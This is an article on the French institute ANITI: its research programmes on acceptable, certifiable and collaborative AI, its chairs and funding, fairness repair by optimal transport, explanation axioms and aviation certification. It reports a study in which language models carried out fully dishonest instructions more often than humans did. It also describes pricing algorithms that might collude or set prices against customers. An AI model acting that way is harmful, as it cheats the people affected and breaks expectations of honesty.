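# ANITI's research programmes on acceptable, certifiable and collaborative AI

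## How ANITI grouped its research chairs into three programmes

The Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) is a French research institute in which universities, public laboratories and companies work together on artificial intelligence. The University of Toulouse coordinates it. ANITI began in 2019 as one of four "interdisciplinary institutes for artificial intelligence", or 3IA, which the French state funded in Toulouse, Paris, Grenoble and Nice. Until 2024 it divided its research teams among three programmes. Acceptable AI dealt with the social, legal and economic conditions under which people might accept AI systems, and with flaws in the data they use. Certifiable AI looked for guarantees strong enough to satisfy, for example, an aviation regulator. Collaborative AI covered assistants, robots and design tools that work with people. In 2024 the state selected ANITI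 again under a new scheme, the AI Clusters, and the institute replaced the three programmes with a longer list.

### The 3IA call and hybrid AI

The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the French research funding agency, published the call for the institutes on 25 July 2018. The call was part of a state programme worth more than €1 billion, according to *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA*, a joint press file of the four institutes published by Université Côte d’Azur. According to ANITI's *General Overview* (2020), Toulouse passed the preselection in November, submitted its detailed project on 19 February 2019, defended it before an international jury on 11 April and received the decision on 26 April. Aude Billard of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, chaired the jury. ANR's *Jury* also lists Michael Jordan, Fei-Fei Li and Kate Crawford as members.

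The label ran for four years and could be renewed. ANITI's launch leaflet, *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (2019), gives a target budget of €100 million for that period, including €24 million from the Occitanie region and €4 million from the Toulouse metropolitan authority. ANITI counted more than 200 researchers and 50 partners, about 30 of them companies.

In its application, ANITI bet on "hybrid AI", its term for combining machine learning, which extracts patterns from data, with symbolic and formal methods, which express constraints and carry out logical reasoning. In the mid-April 2019 version of its project, ANITI (2019) conceded that absolute guarantees of reliability are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to give for many learning systems taken in isolation. It proposed two hybrid approaches to this problem. In Hybrid Track 1, researchers would translate a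 trained model into logical constraints and then reason about those. Hybrid Track 2 included using trained models alongside equations from physics, and replacing slow or incomplete physical models with learned ones. Work on statistics, optimisation and scientific computing was to supply the mathematics for both tracks.

### What a chair was, and what a programme was for

A chair at ANITI is a small funded team made up of a principal investigator, associated researchers, postdocs and doctoral students. An integrative programme brought several chairs together with industrial partners to work jointly on the problems of one or more application sectors. The 2019 planning documents describe two forces on every chair, the "pull" of application problems and the "push" of theoretical research. ANITI colour-coded the chairs by the balance between these forces: blue for those close to theory, pink for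 those close to application, and purple for those in between. Applications could lie outside industry, as with a chair on AI and legal thinking.

Each programme had two co-leaders, an academic who held one of its chairs and an industrial counterpart. In 2020 these were Leila Amgoud and Marjorie Allain-Moulet for acceptable AI, Serge Gratton and Grégory Flandin for certifiable AI, and Nicolas Mansard and Christophe Merle for collaborative AI. César Hidalgo later replaced Amgoud.

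In practice, industry often influenced the chairs' research through doctoral students. Slides from the institute's conference, ANITI's *Theme 6* (2020), show that Claire Pagetti's chair on certification had one doctoral student working with the chipmaker NXP and another with Airbus. Gratton's chair had a student with the computer company Atos under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a firm employs a doctoral student.

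### From seven programmes to three

The project that ANITI took to the jury had seven programmes:

- fair and representative data
- acceptable AI
- autonomous critical systems
- AI assistants
- advanced robotics
- sustainability
- the design of systems and products

ANITI's research was originally meant to serve four sectors: transport, industry, health and the environment. By July 2019, ANITI's *IPs and Proposed Chairs* (2019) listed three programmes and two sectors: transport and mobility, and robotics for industry, including "cobots", which work alongside people in a shared space.

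ANITI merged the acceptable AI and fair data programmes by combining their summaries, almost word for word, under a title that named both. It kept the programme on autonomous critical systems intact and added "certifiable AI" to its title. It also combined assistants, robotics and system design into a single programme called "Assistants for design, decision and optimized industry processes", which it was calling collaborative AI by September 2020.

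This history explains some placements that otherwise look odd. Nicolas Dobigeon's chair on satellite data and Fabrice Gamboa's on simulating physical systems were placed in acceptable AI, although neither has much to do with social acceptance. They had belonged to the fair data programme, which covered biased samples, rare events and the merging of measurements from many instruments. Thomas Schiex, who works on protein design, came to collaborative AI from system design.

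The sustainability programme had no successor. It would have concentrated on the water cycle: flash floods and tornadoes, coastal erosion and sea level, soil moisture, rivers and groundwater. ANITI had proposed seven chairs for it and kept none. It also dropped the three proposed medical chairs: Isabelle Berry's on imaging, Sandrine Andrieu's on predicting illness and Olivier Deguine's on robot-assisted medicine. The April summary of the fair data programme had ended with a list of sectors that included the environment, agriculture and health, and ANITI accordingly removed that list in July. It still gave an assistant for doctors as an example for the third programme and mentioned climate analysis in connection with Dobigeon's chair, though now mainly as a support for transport and other sectors.

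ANITI gave no reason for any of this in its 2019 documents. The jury's choice of chairs is the most likely explanation. The April proposal named about forty candidates, with staggered starting dates. The launch leaflet lists 22 names as chairs validated by the jury, all of them from the April list and none from the sustainability or medical proposals. A programme with no chairs could hardly have continued. But the order of events is unknown. The jury may have turned down the candidates in these two sectors, or ANITI may have dropped the sectors first and then withdrawn the candidates.

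### The final grouping

ANITI lists eight chairs under each programme for the years 2019 to 2024.

| Acceptable AI | Certifiable AI | Collaborative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leila Amgoud: argumentation and persuasion | Jérôme Bolte: large-scale optimisation | Rachid Alami: cognitive and interactive robotics |
| Jean-François Bonnefon: moral AI | Daniel Delahaye: air traffic and urban mobility | Frédéric Dehais: neuroadaptive technology for human–machine teams |
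| Céline Castets-Renard: law, accountability and trust | Serge Gratton: data assimilation and machine learning | Hélène Fargier: knowledge compilation, uncertainty and preferences |
| Nicolas Dobigeon: inference from heterogeneous data | Jean-Bernard Lasserre: polynomial optimisation | Nicolas Mansard: artificial and natural movement |
| Fabrice Gamboa: geometric tools for physical models | Jean-Michel Loubès: fair and robust learning | Thomas Schiex: design using intuition and logic |
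| César Hidalgo: augmented society | Joao Marques-Silva: explaining and verifying deep learners | Thomas Serre: reverse-engineering the visual system |
| Bruno Jullien: AI and market competition | Claire Pagetti: certification of systems based on machine learning | Louise Travé-Massuyès: diagnosis from models and data |
| Jean-Michel Loubès: fair and robust learning | Jérôme Renault: game theory and AI | Rufin VanRullen: deep learning with semantic, cognitive and biological constraints |

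That makes 24 entries but 23 chairs, because Jean-Michel Loubès is listed twice. Other published counts differ, mostly because of three mathematicians. In its 2019 leaflet, ANITI wrote that the jury had validated 21 chairs, but it listed 22 names and gave 22 among its key figures, so 21 looks like a mistake. Jean-Bernard Lasserre and Marc Teboulle then joined, bringing the total in the September 2020 overview to 24 people. The final list omits Teboulle, which leaves 23, or 24 if Loubès is counted once per programme. The 24 that ANITI has used for the whole period may come from either count. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, also gives 24 for ANITI, and 150 across the four institutes.

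### Twelve themes across the programmes

The programmes were only half of the structure. ANITI also sorted the scientific problems that came out of the chairs and the companies' use cases into twelve themes, each with two to four "threads":

- learning with little or complex data
- safe design and embeddability
- data and anomalies
- explainability
- fair learning
- AI and physical models
- AI and society
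- language
- neuroscience and AI
- optimisation and game theory
- automated reasoning and decision making
- robotics and AI

ANITI assigned four themes to acceptable AI, six to certifiable AI and five to collaborative AI. This total of fifteen counts three themes twice, because explainability and fair learning belonged to both acceptable and certifiable AI, and automated reasoning belonged to both certifiable and collaborative AI.

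The programmes overlap even more than this suggests. Explainability, the study of why a model gives the output it does, is one example. Research on it follows three methods. The first represents the model as logical clauses and derives explanations from them, which is rigorous but hard to scale up. The second disturbs the inputs and measures how the output changes, which is quick but carries no formal guarantee. The third combines the two. ANITI names five chair holders for the theme: Amgoud from acceptable AI, Marques-Silva from certifiable AI, Loubès from both, and Schiex and Travé-Massuyès from collaborative AI, even though the theme officially had no connection to that third programme.

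So a chair's programme is a poor guide to its methods. The programme shows which industrial goal Travé-Massuyès's team served, but the themes are a better guide to whose techniques it shared.

### Selection as an AI Cluster

On 15 June 2023 the ANR published the call for AI Clusters, centres for both research and training. Its account of the process, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*, describes an evaluation committee of 16 people, co-chaired by Stuart Russell, professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the company Helsing. The four 3IA institutes were evaluated in a separate round with no preselection. They submitted their applications on 28 September and appeared before the committee on 30 October. The committee recommended two of them immediately and told the other two to resize their projects, but the ANR's account does not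 name the institutes in either group. The committee had finished evaluating all four by 19 December.

The state then cut the national budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five, and applicants had to submit revised plans in spring 2024. Nine clusters were selected. Université de Toulouse (2024) announced in May that ANITI was one of them, but the prime minister did not sign the formal decision until 4 November.

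ANITI received €20 million from the state, the smallest grant, as did three other clusters; the Paris institute PR[AI]RIE got €75 million and Grenoble's MIAI €70 million. The Cour des comptes puts private co-financing for ANITI at 20%, exactly the minimum in the call and the lowest rate of the nine clusters. *Artificial And Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (Gratton and Redon, 2024) gives a forecast budget of €90 million, made up of the state's €20 million, €30 million from industry, €20 million from academic partners, and €10 million each from the region and other sources. The industrial and regional sums were targets. If the auditors' 20% refers to the state grant, as rates above 200% for two other clusters suggest, private co-financing was only about €4 million. That figure and the €30 million from industry may count different things, such as cash and the time of seconded engineers,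 but the gap is wide enough that the €90 million is best read as the budget ANITI hoped for.

Gratton and Redon counted 300 team members, among them 120 researchers, 120 doctoral students and 50 engineers on secondment from companies.

The Cour des comptes credits the 3IA institutes with starting to give French AI research a structure, and the clusters with putting all the centres on the same footing. It also argues that the 2019 jury gave too much weight to the projects on paper and too little to the strength of the universities behind them, and that slow starts left the chosen research directions at risk of going out of date. It dates the institutes' effective start to 2021, which is somewhat harsh on ANITI, whose slides show doctoral students at work in 2020. The criticism about outdated directions is stronger, since ANITI drew up its three programmes in 2019 and none of them had generative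 AI as its subject. The Cour des comptes adds that four years of funding was too short for the 3IA institutes, and that cluster money goes mostly to temporary posts with no assurance of permanence. Both complaints apply to ANITI, whose chairs again run for four years.

### The new chairs and programmes

ANITI opened its own competition for new chairs in February 2023, four months before the state's call, and received 51 proposals. In April 2024 a jury of 14 experts made the final selection of 19 chairs, which have 37 principal investigators because some of the new formats allow several leaders. ANITI gives the total as 18, but its breakdown adds up to 19: eight individual chairs, three "synergy" chairs with up to four leaders each, six industrial chairs to which companies are expected to contribute substantially, and two chairs meant to attract researchers from abroad. The number has since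 changed. François Bachoc's chair on uncertainty, worth €350,000, ended early in 2025 when he left for Lille, and Bachoc writes in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems* that a larger ANITI chair called TRIAL absorbed the project. ANITI has also opened a further call for chairs.

The new integrative programmes took longer to settle. In November 2024 Gratton and Redon announced eight but described only three, with five "to come". The list that ANITI had on its website in July 2026 has seven:

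- DEEL: certifiable AI for critical embedded systems
- FOR: trustworthy and generative AI for critical processes
- PhysimAI: AI for simulation and virtual sensors
- IndustryXAI: cobots, planning and supply chains, and the detection of faults in machines
- AI4ENV: Earth observation, climate modelling and decisions about climate change
- AI4Decarbo: air traffic, electric vehicles and power systems
- ADoptAI: social acceptance, law, and the study of the brain at work with machines

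ANITI has not published a list matching the old programmes to the new ones, so they can only be matched by subject. Certifiable AI corresponds most closely to DEEL, a project of academic and industrial engineers that already worked with ANITI's chairs in 2020. Its air traffic work fits in AI4Decarbo, where the aim is now to find flight paths that do less harm to the climate. Acceptable AI's work on law and public attitudes is now in ADoptAI, while measures of bias are among the topics of both DEEL and FOR. Collaborative AI's work on robots and fault diagnosis fits in IndustryXAI, but its research on the brain at work has moved to ADoptAI. PhysimAI covers the physical modelling that was previously divided between acceptable and certifiable AI. It appears to be a new name for AI4SAVE, which had the same subtitle in 2024.

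FOR is the truly new programme. Gratton and Redon listed reasoning, hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and the auditing of large language models among its subjects. AI4ENV brings back much of what ANITI dropped in 2019. The environment is again one of ANITI's target sectors, alongside transport and industry, but health has not returned as a programme. When the cluster officially launched on 7 July 2025, Université de Toulouse (2025) named the ocean forecasting centre Mercator Océan and the electricity grid operator RTE among its supporters, along with Airbus, Thales and Safran.

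As of July 2026, ANITI marked only DEEL as "Approved". It did not explain what approval involves, and programmes without the label may still be active. According to ANITI, AI4ENV, for example, has a 17-member steering committee, with ten members from academic laboratories, and can draw on three chairs. Its short-term plans are events, part-funding for research engineers on joint projects, and internships for students who may go on to a doctorate with a company. In the longer term, it aims to create new industrial chairs.

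## Acceptable AI: fairness, explanation, law and public attitudes

In its 2019 plans, ANITI gave the acceptable AI programme two aims. The programme was to make systems that contain AI socially, economically, legally and ethically acceptable, and to obtain fair and representative data so that skewed samples would not lead to skewed decisions. The first aim rested on the psychological premise that people accept a system more readily if they can understand its results and if it behaves as a person would. ANITI expected a trade-off, since explainable or human-like systems might be slower or perform less well, and it planned for the programme to study this too.

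The chairs of Nicolas Dobigeon and Fabrice Gamboa, inherited from the fair data programme, came under the second aim. According to ANITI's summaries, Dobigeon was to extract hidden properties from data that differ in source, scale and date, and Gamboa was to apply geometry to computer simulations. Gamboa also helped devise the programme's main method for removing bias from data.

### Measuring and repairing bias

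Jean-Michel Loubes's chair set out to build learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees of fairness. A model can be accurate but unfair because it imitates past decisions. In *Can I trust my algorithm*, Loubes and Risser (2023) give the example of a neural network that recommends jobs from online biographies and was trained on more than 400,000 earlier recommendations. If it suggests "surgeon" for a man, it should still do so when every "he" in the biography is changed to "she".

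A standard measure of such bias is disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' chances of a favourable decision:

disparate impact = P(favourable | group A) / P(favourable | group B)

Here A is the disadvantaged group. If a bank approves 30% of women's applications and 60% of men's, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Parity would give 1. A common threshold, from American employment guidelines, is 0.8, so this bank falls well short.

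The ratio does not depend on whether the decisions were right. It can therefore be used where the true outcomes are unknown, but a bank could also reach 1 by approving bad loans. Another measure, equality of odds, requires the algorithm to perform equally well for both groups. Loubes and Risser warn that the various measures may be incompatible, so someone has to choose between them on legal or ethical grounds.

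To repair a biased system, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, changed the data and left the classifier alone, since companies may be unwilling or unable to rebuild their models. The paper dates from the year before ANITI opened, but Loubes is one of its authors and ANITI lists it among his chair's publications. Deleting the gender column is not enough, because other variables, such as working hours, may reveal a person's gender. The method removes that information from the other variables as well:

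1. Split the data by group and look at how each group's values are spread.
2. Pair members of the two groups so that the total cost of moving one group's values onto the other's is as small as possible, where the cost is the squared distance. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that finds such pairings. With a single variable the solution is to match ranks: the woman with the median working hours among women goes with the man who has the median among men.
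3. Move both members of each pair to a point between them, weighted by the sizes of the groups. If the two medians are 36 and 42 hours and the groups are equally large, both people now count as working 39 hours.
4. Give the classifier these new values.

The new values form a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution that lies closest on average to the two original ones. Once both groups follow it, nobody can guess a person's group from the data better than chance, and any classifier that uses only these data will have a disparate impact of 1. Del Barrio and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much the repair can reduce accuracy. The limit grows with the distance the data have to move, which is the argument for moving both groups to a distribution between them.

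Real groups are rarely the same size, so one person may have several partners. If the program replaces each person with an average over the partners, the two groups end up similar but not identical. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each person into weighted copies, one for each partner, which makes the two groups identical.

They tested this on the Adult Income data set, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used five numerical variables, including age, education and working hours. Before repair, the ratio for women against men was 0.496 with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, and 0.484 with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. After repair, it was 1 for both. The error rate rose only from 20.64% to 20.77% for logistic regression, but from 16.8% to 20.45% for the random forest.

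Making the predictions fairer therefore barely reduced the simple model's performance, but it removed nearly all of the forest's advantage. Part of that loss may have arisen because the team trained both classifiers on the original data and repaired only the test data, so the forest had to classify combinations of values unlike those in its training data. A forest trained on repaired data might do better.

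A partial repair loses less accuracy than a full one. Del Barrio and colleagues showed that if the groups start far enough apart, an algorithm can still tell them apart perfectly after everyone has been moved 95% of the way. They proposed a random repair instead, which either repairs a person's data completely or leaves it unchanged, with a set probability. With logistic regression, repairing 30% of people was enough to reach the 0.8 level, at an error rate of 20.68%. Moving everyone part of the way required 55% of the full distance and gave an error rate of 21.36%. With the random forest, both methods needed a setting of 50%, and the error rate was 19.27% for the random repair and 20.76% for moving everyone.

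Both versions face objections of principle. With the coin, two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions. Full repair requires knowing each person's gender and assigns different values to a man and a woman who both work 40 hours, which a critic could call discrimination in itself. A defender could reply that 40 hours may mean something different in a group that typically works fewer, but whether the law accepts this reply is not a mathematical question.

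The 2018 algorithm could also repair data only for people already in the data set. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) extends the repair to new observations, such as a bank's next applicant, with theoretical guarantees. Members of the chair also trained neural networks with the transport distance as a penalty on biased outputs. According to ANITI's *Fair Learning* (2020), they were also looking for bias in industrial data with Airbus, Renault and Thales. In such data the problem is more likely to be wrong labels or too few examples from some operating conditions, so this research is close to Loubes's work on robustness for certifiable AI.

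### Explanations that contradict each other

Leila Amgoud's chair worked on the first half of the premise, that people accept what they can understand. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) describes trust as crucial for the acceptance of automated systems, and explanation as an important way to improve that trust. Because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, Amgoud set out as axioms the properties an explanation method should have, and worked out which of them a single method can satisfy together.

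The explanations in question are mostly "sufficient reasons", facts about a case that are enough to fix the decision: the bank refused the loan because the client is unemployed. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, list ten axioms for methods that look for such reasons in a sample of cases. Five of them carry most of the argument:

- Feasibility: the reason consists of facts about the case itself.
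- Validity: no case in the sample fits the reason but received a different decision.
- Success: every decision gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: reasons for different decisions can never both fit the same case.
- Irreducibility: the reason contains nothing superfluous.

Explanation methods use samples because checking a reason against every possible input takes too long. Logic solvers can do this full check for some kinds of model, but they can handle only fairly small neural networks. LIME and Anchors, two well-known explanation tools, test their reasons on cases similar to the one they are explaining.

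*Explaining Explanation* (Amgoud and Lorini, 2022) shows that explanations drawn from a sample of data can contradict each other. In its example, a model predicts whether someone will go hiking. One explanation is "no hike, because not on vacation", and another is "hike, because no meeting". Both apply on a day with neither a vacation nor a meeting, so at least one of them is incorrect. The sample of seven days includes no such day, so it doesn't reveal the contradiction.

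Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier proved in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023) that no method that draws minimal reasons from a sample can guarantee both success (every decision gets an explanation) and coherence (reasons for different decisions never fit the same case). The version of the proof in the 2024 paper needs only three cases, which can be illustrated with applicants at a bank. The first owns a home but has no job, and gets a small loan. The second has a job but no home, and gets a large loan. The third has neither and gets nothing. The only minimal reason for the first decision is "owns a home", and the only one for the second is "has a job". A fourth applicant with a home and a job would fit both reasons, yet can receive only one decision. To avoid this contradiction, the method must leave one of the first two applicants without an explanation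 or add a superfluous fact to a reason.

The alternative is to resolve such clashes through argumentation. In the system built by Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, an argument is a minimal reason together with the decision it supports. Two arguments attack each other if their reasons can fit the same case but their decisions differ. A program looks for "stable" sets of arguments, which contain no attacks among themselves and attack every argument outside the set. If there are several, it selects some by a rule, such as choosing those that cover the most cases, and keeps only the arguments that appear in all the selected sets. The remaining reasons never contradict each other, but some cases are left without an explanation.

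Clashes were common in tests on five data sets, which included records of loans and reoffending. When the sample held half of all possible cases, fewer than 4% of the arguments in any data set were free from attack. Even with 94% of possible cases, the share was only between 39% and 67%. The test is harsh because one side of a clash may be right and because, as the three researchers point out, real cases may fall within a small part of what is possible.

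An earlier method by Amgoud, which discarded every attacked argument, explained no cases. Selecting the largest stable sets explained between 40% and 60% of cases. Selecting the sets that cover the most cases explained from 14% of cases in the income data to 96% in the reoffending data.

A bank that must give every customer a reason cannot use a method that provides none for half of them. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui draw the same conclusion from laws on the right to an explanation, and choose to give up irreducibility instead. Their example is a data set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. The short explanations are that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and that a crow is a bird because it has feathers, but these would conflict if an animal had both features. One method that avoids every such conflict needed 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope's classification,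 including its four legs and its lack of venom.

A second method fits a decision tree that agrees with the original model on the whole sample, then explains the tree. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", while the crow is classified as a bird because it has feathers and gives no milk. However, the tree may differ from the original model on any animal outside the sample, so the explanation strictly applies only to the tree.

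In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) apply the same approach to counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision, for example that Alice would have got the loan with an income of $35,000. They set out nine axioms, found seven combinations that no method can satisfy, and derived five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods produce just one of these types, a change that reverses the decision in a single case. Three of the types had gone unrecognised. Some types explain a whole class of decisions, but such explanations do not always exist. In one example, a model recommends the beach only on hot days, so heat is necessary for that recommendation. It recommends the mountains in two quite different situations, and no single fact is necessary for that recommendation.

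All these tests used data sets, not people, so they don't show whether explanations make anyone more willing to accept a decision. Amgoud's results show when explanations are consistent, but a short, incorrect reason could well be more persuasive than a consistent one with 14 parts.

### How people judge machines

The other half of the premise was that people prefer machines that behave like people. Jean-François Bonnefon's Moral AI chair was to compare algorithmic with human decisions and measure what ordinary citizens think about dilemmas in which every option has a drawback, such as those facing the designers of autonomous vehicles. César Hidalgo's chair originally covered data tools for the public and government, but he also produced the most direct test of whether people hold machines to human standards.

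*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book by Hidalgo and four co-authors, reports more than 80 experiments built on short scenarios, many with bad outcomes such as a car accident, a biased hiring decision or a failed response to a tsunami. Participants were randomly assigned to read that either a person or a machine had taken the same action. They then rated the action, for instance on how harmful and how morally wrong it was. Because the two versions differed only in who acted, any gap between the ratings reflects an attitude to machines.

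The gaps were systematic. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, and they judged machines more harshly than humans for physical harm but less harshly for unfair treatment. The scenarios were hypothetical, and reactions to a real accident might differ. Still, the results count against the simple form of the premise, since people may not forgive a machine as readily as a human even if it behaves in exactly the same way. They also bear on Loubes's work, because if the public is more lenient towards a biased algorithm than towards a biased manager, public acceptance is a poor test of fairness and somebody has to measure the bias directly.

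A 2025 study in *Nature* by Bonnefon and colleagues raises a different doubt about acceptance, that people may be more dishonest when they delegate tasks to AI. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, the figure fell to between 12% and 16%.

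The vague interface let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. The study found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human assistants did. Those models are now old, so their exact compliance rates matter less than the finding about the people instructing them. People can have bad reasons for being very willing to use a machine. In this study, a machine that refused more often, as human assistants did, would have been less convenient for its users but better for everyone else.

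### Law, competition and auditing

Céline Castets-Renard's chair studied who is accountable for an AI system's decisions, and under what rules. ANITI named consumer protection, liability and insurance as areas that needed work before AI could earn social trust. It also pointed to a French rule that administrative decisions must be explainable, which lawyers would have to clarify once officials began to use AI. Amgoud's results show that the details of such a rule matter, because a law that requires contradiction-free explanations for everyone may have to allow long ones.

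The lawyers and mathematicians worked together on these questions. Laurent Risser, an applied mathematician, was Castets-Renard's co-chair, and the two helped to organise a workshop on law and machine learning at a major AI conference in 2020, with about 50 participants. One item on ANITI's roadmap for fair learning was to translate legal constraints into constraints that an algorithm can handle, and vice versa. This is difficult because French criminal law punishes discrimination without specifying a ratio, such as 0.8, that would be easy to program as a threshold. Loubes and Risser's 2023 slides present the penalty, three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, alongside an imagined excuse that the algorithm was entirely to blame.

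Bruno Jullien's chair brought in economics, mainly to study whether pricing algorithms lead to collusion. Two sellers' programs might each learn that cutting prices starts a price war and settle on high prices without any human agreeing to fix them. Jullien also planned to study predatory pricing, mergers between companies that hold large amounts of data, and whether AI can in practice give one firm a monopoly. ANITI treated these as questions of acceptability because the public would have little reason to welcome AI that raised prices. The 2019 plans for this chair and Castets-Renard's are better evidence of ANITI's questions than of its findings.

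Since 2024 the work has continued in new chairs and fits most naturally within the ADoptAI programme. The Center for Moral AI succeeds Bonnefon's chair and drops the assumption that moral norms are fixed. If people's views shift as they live with AI, engineers cannot rely permanently on a single survey of what the public thinks a machine should do.

Another new chair combines law, mathematics and economics to study the auditing of AI. The plans that Loubes and Risser presented in 2023 for TRIAL, the chair that later absorbed Bachoc's project, already included the technical side of such audits. An outside auditor usually cannot see inside a model and can make only a limited number of queries. Loubes and Risser wanted to use those queries to find the regions of the data where a model is unfair, including bias against combinations of groups that nobody had thought to record, and to extend the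 method to generative models. They also wanted to detect what they call disloyalty, as when a seller's algorithm sets the price according to the customer's location. To do that, the auditor has to infer from the outside what the algorithm actually optimises.

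## Certifiable AI: guarantees for safety-critical systems

Before an aircraft system can enter service, its maker has to convince an authority that it is safe. *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* (2019), from Claire Pagetti's chair at ANITI, describes certification as the evaluation of an argument. The maker argues that the system, including its architecture, settings and safeguards, meets a set of objectives, and the authority decides whether the argument holds. Aviation standards set the objectives for whole systems (ARP4754), software (DO-178) and electronic hardware (DO-254). For software, engineers refine each requirement until they can trace it to particular lines of code, so an inspector can check which requirement any line serves. They then test the code against the requirements.

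Nobody can do this with a neural network. Its code is a generic program that multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends on weights that no engineer wrote. In a network that finds runways in images, no single weight stands for "runway", and the closest thing to a specification is the set of training images. Pagetti's chair therefore considered the existing standards inapplicable and listed questions they leave open, such as how to choose training and test data, how far to trust a given output, and how to provide redundancy. Aircraft makers usually guard against failure by installing a second, independent unit, but two networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistake.

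ANITI (2019) described a certifiable AI programme that would design and validate autonomous systems at every level, from a single embedded function to a vehicle, a fleet and the whole transport system. It would also cover maintenance, for example by automating parts of an aircraft's 100-hour inspection. Absolute guarantees might be impossible for a learning system alone, so Joao Marques-Silva was to translate trained models into logic and Serge Gratton was to combine them with physical models. Pagetti and Daniel Delahaye were to apply the results.

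### From hazard to safeguard

Pagetti's chair started with a system that uses cameras to determine an aircraft's position at an airport. One component, the visual odometer, estimates the aircraft's movement by tracking landmarks from one image to the next. A neural network detects lanes, markings and signposts. A third component combines both results with satellite positioning, motion sensors and a certified map of the airport.

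The hazard analysis began with the worst failure, an undetected position error, which could lead to a collision with people or other vehicles. The team therefore required that no single fault could cause this failure and that its probability be at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or once in ten million hours. A test aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 1,140 years to log that many hours, so testing alone cannot show that the system meets the probability requirement before it enters service.

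The team then examined how each component could contribute. The visual odometer can fail in two ways. It may give no position, or one with a large stated error, in which case the rest of the system can avoid relying on it. The dangerous case is a wrong position with a small stated error. Smoke, poor light, reflections on water and sharp shadows can cause this. The algorithm itself can also cause it in perfect conditions, much as a passenger who sees a neighbouring train pull out may feel their own train moving backwards.

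The team described this last kind of hazard as new and had not yet assigned probabilities to any of the hazards on its list. Assigning them is probably the hardest step, because engineers have failure rates for sensors and processors but no comparable record of how often a scene will cause an algorithm to make an error.

A runtime monitor, which does not require this number, is an independent system that watches the learned component and reacts when a situation becomes dangerous. Safety engineers have long used such monitors, but as ANITI noted in 2020, the designers of a monitor for a learned component have no formal specification of what that component should do. Joris Guérin, a postdoc in the chair, was to build a monitor for a drone's emergency landing system, and in 2021 he published a paper with Kevin Delmas and Jérémie Guiochet on certifying such landings in cities.

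Much of this work took place alongside DEEL, whose certification group of 11 partners from aviation, the car industry, railways and energy met for two days every month. Its task was to identify the main obstacles to justified confidence in systems that contain machine learning, and it produced a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse technology institute that ran DEEL, said in its *Dossier de presse ANITI* (2021) that transferring the project into ANITI's certifiable AI programme would help both grow.

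### The aviation standard

DEEL's group also wanted to supply material to the bodies that write standards. The most important of these for ANITI is a joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International. EUROCAE's half, called WG-114, first met in August 2019. The slides from 2020 show the process the committee then had in mind:

1. Engineers assign safety requirements to the part of the system that uses machine learning.
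2. They collect and check separate data sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train a model and verify it.
4. They convert it into the version that will run on board, implement that version in code or hardware, and verify it again.

The second verification is necessary because the two versions can behave differently. A team might train a network with 32-bit numbers and run it with 16-bit ones, or use a different algorithm for the same mathematical operation. Small rounding errors may then add up. Théo Beuzeville, a doctoral student in Gratton's chair, was to analyse these errors. Iban Guinebert, the student working with the chipmaker NXP, was to study what happens to a network when the chip running it develops a fault, and how the chip's safety manager should respond.

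The committee's main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Companion documents on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, have a target date of June 2027.

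The regulator's rules are not final either. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet answered the comments by September 2026. That proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

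Seven years after WG-114 first met, a company that wants to certify a learned system has neither a finished standard nor final European rules. Several members of Pagetti's chair take part in the committee, which is led by people from Airbus and Thales. An outsider can hardly tell how much of the draft came from ANITI, since many companies and authorities have to agree on the text.

### Explanations that come with a proof

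Marques-Silva's chair, DeepLever, tried to get guarantees from the model itself. A formal explanation is a minimal set of input features that suffices to fix the model's prediction. If v is the input in question, a set of features X suffices when the following holds:

for every possible input x: if x agrees with v on all the features in X, then model(x) = model(v)

As in Leila Amgoud's work, a minimal reason contains nothing unnecessary, but here it has to hold for every possible input, not only for a sample of cases.

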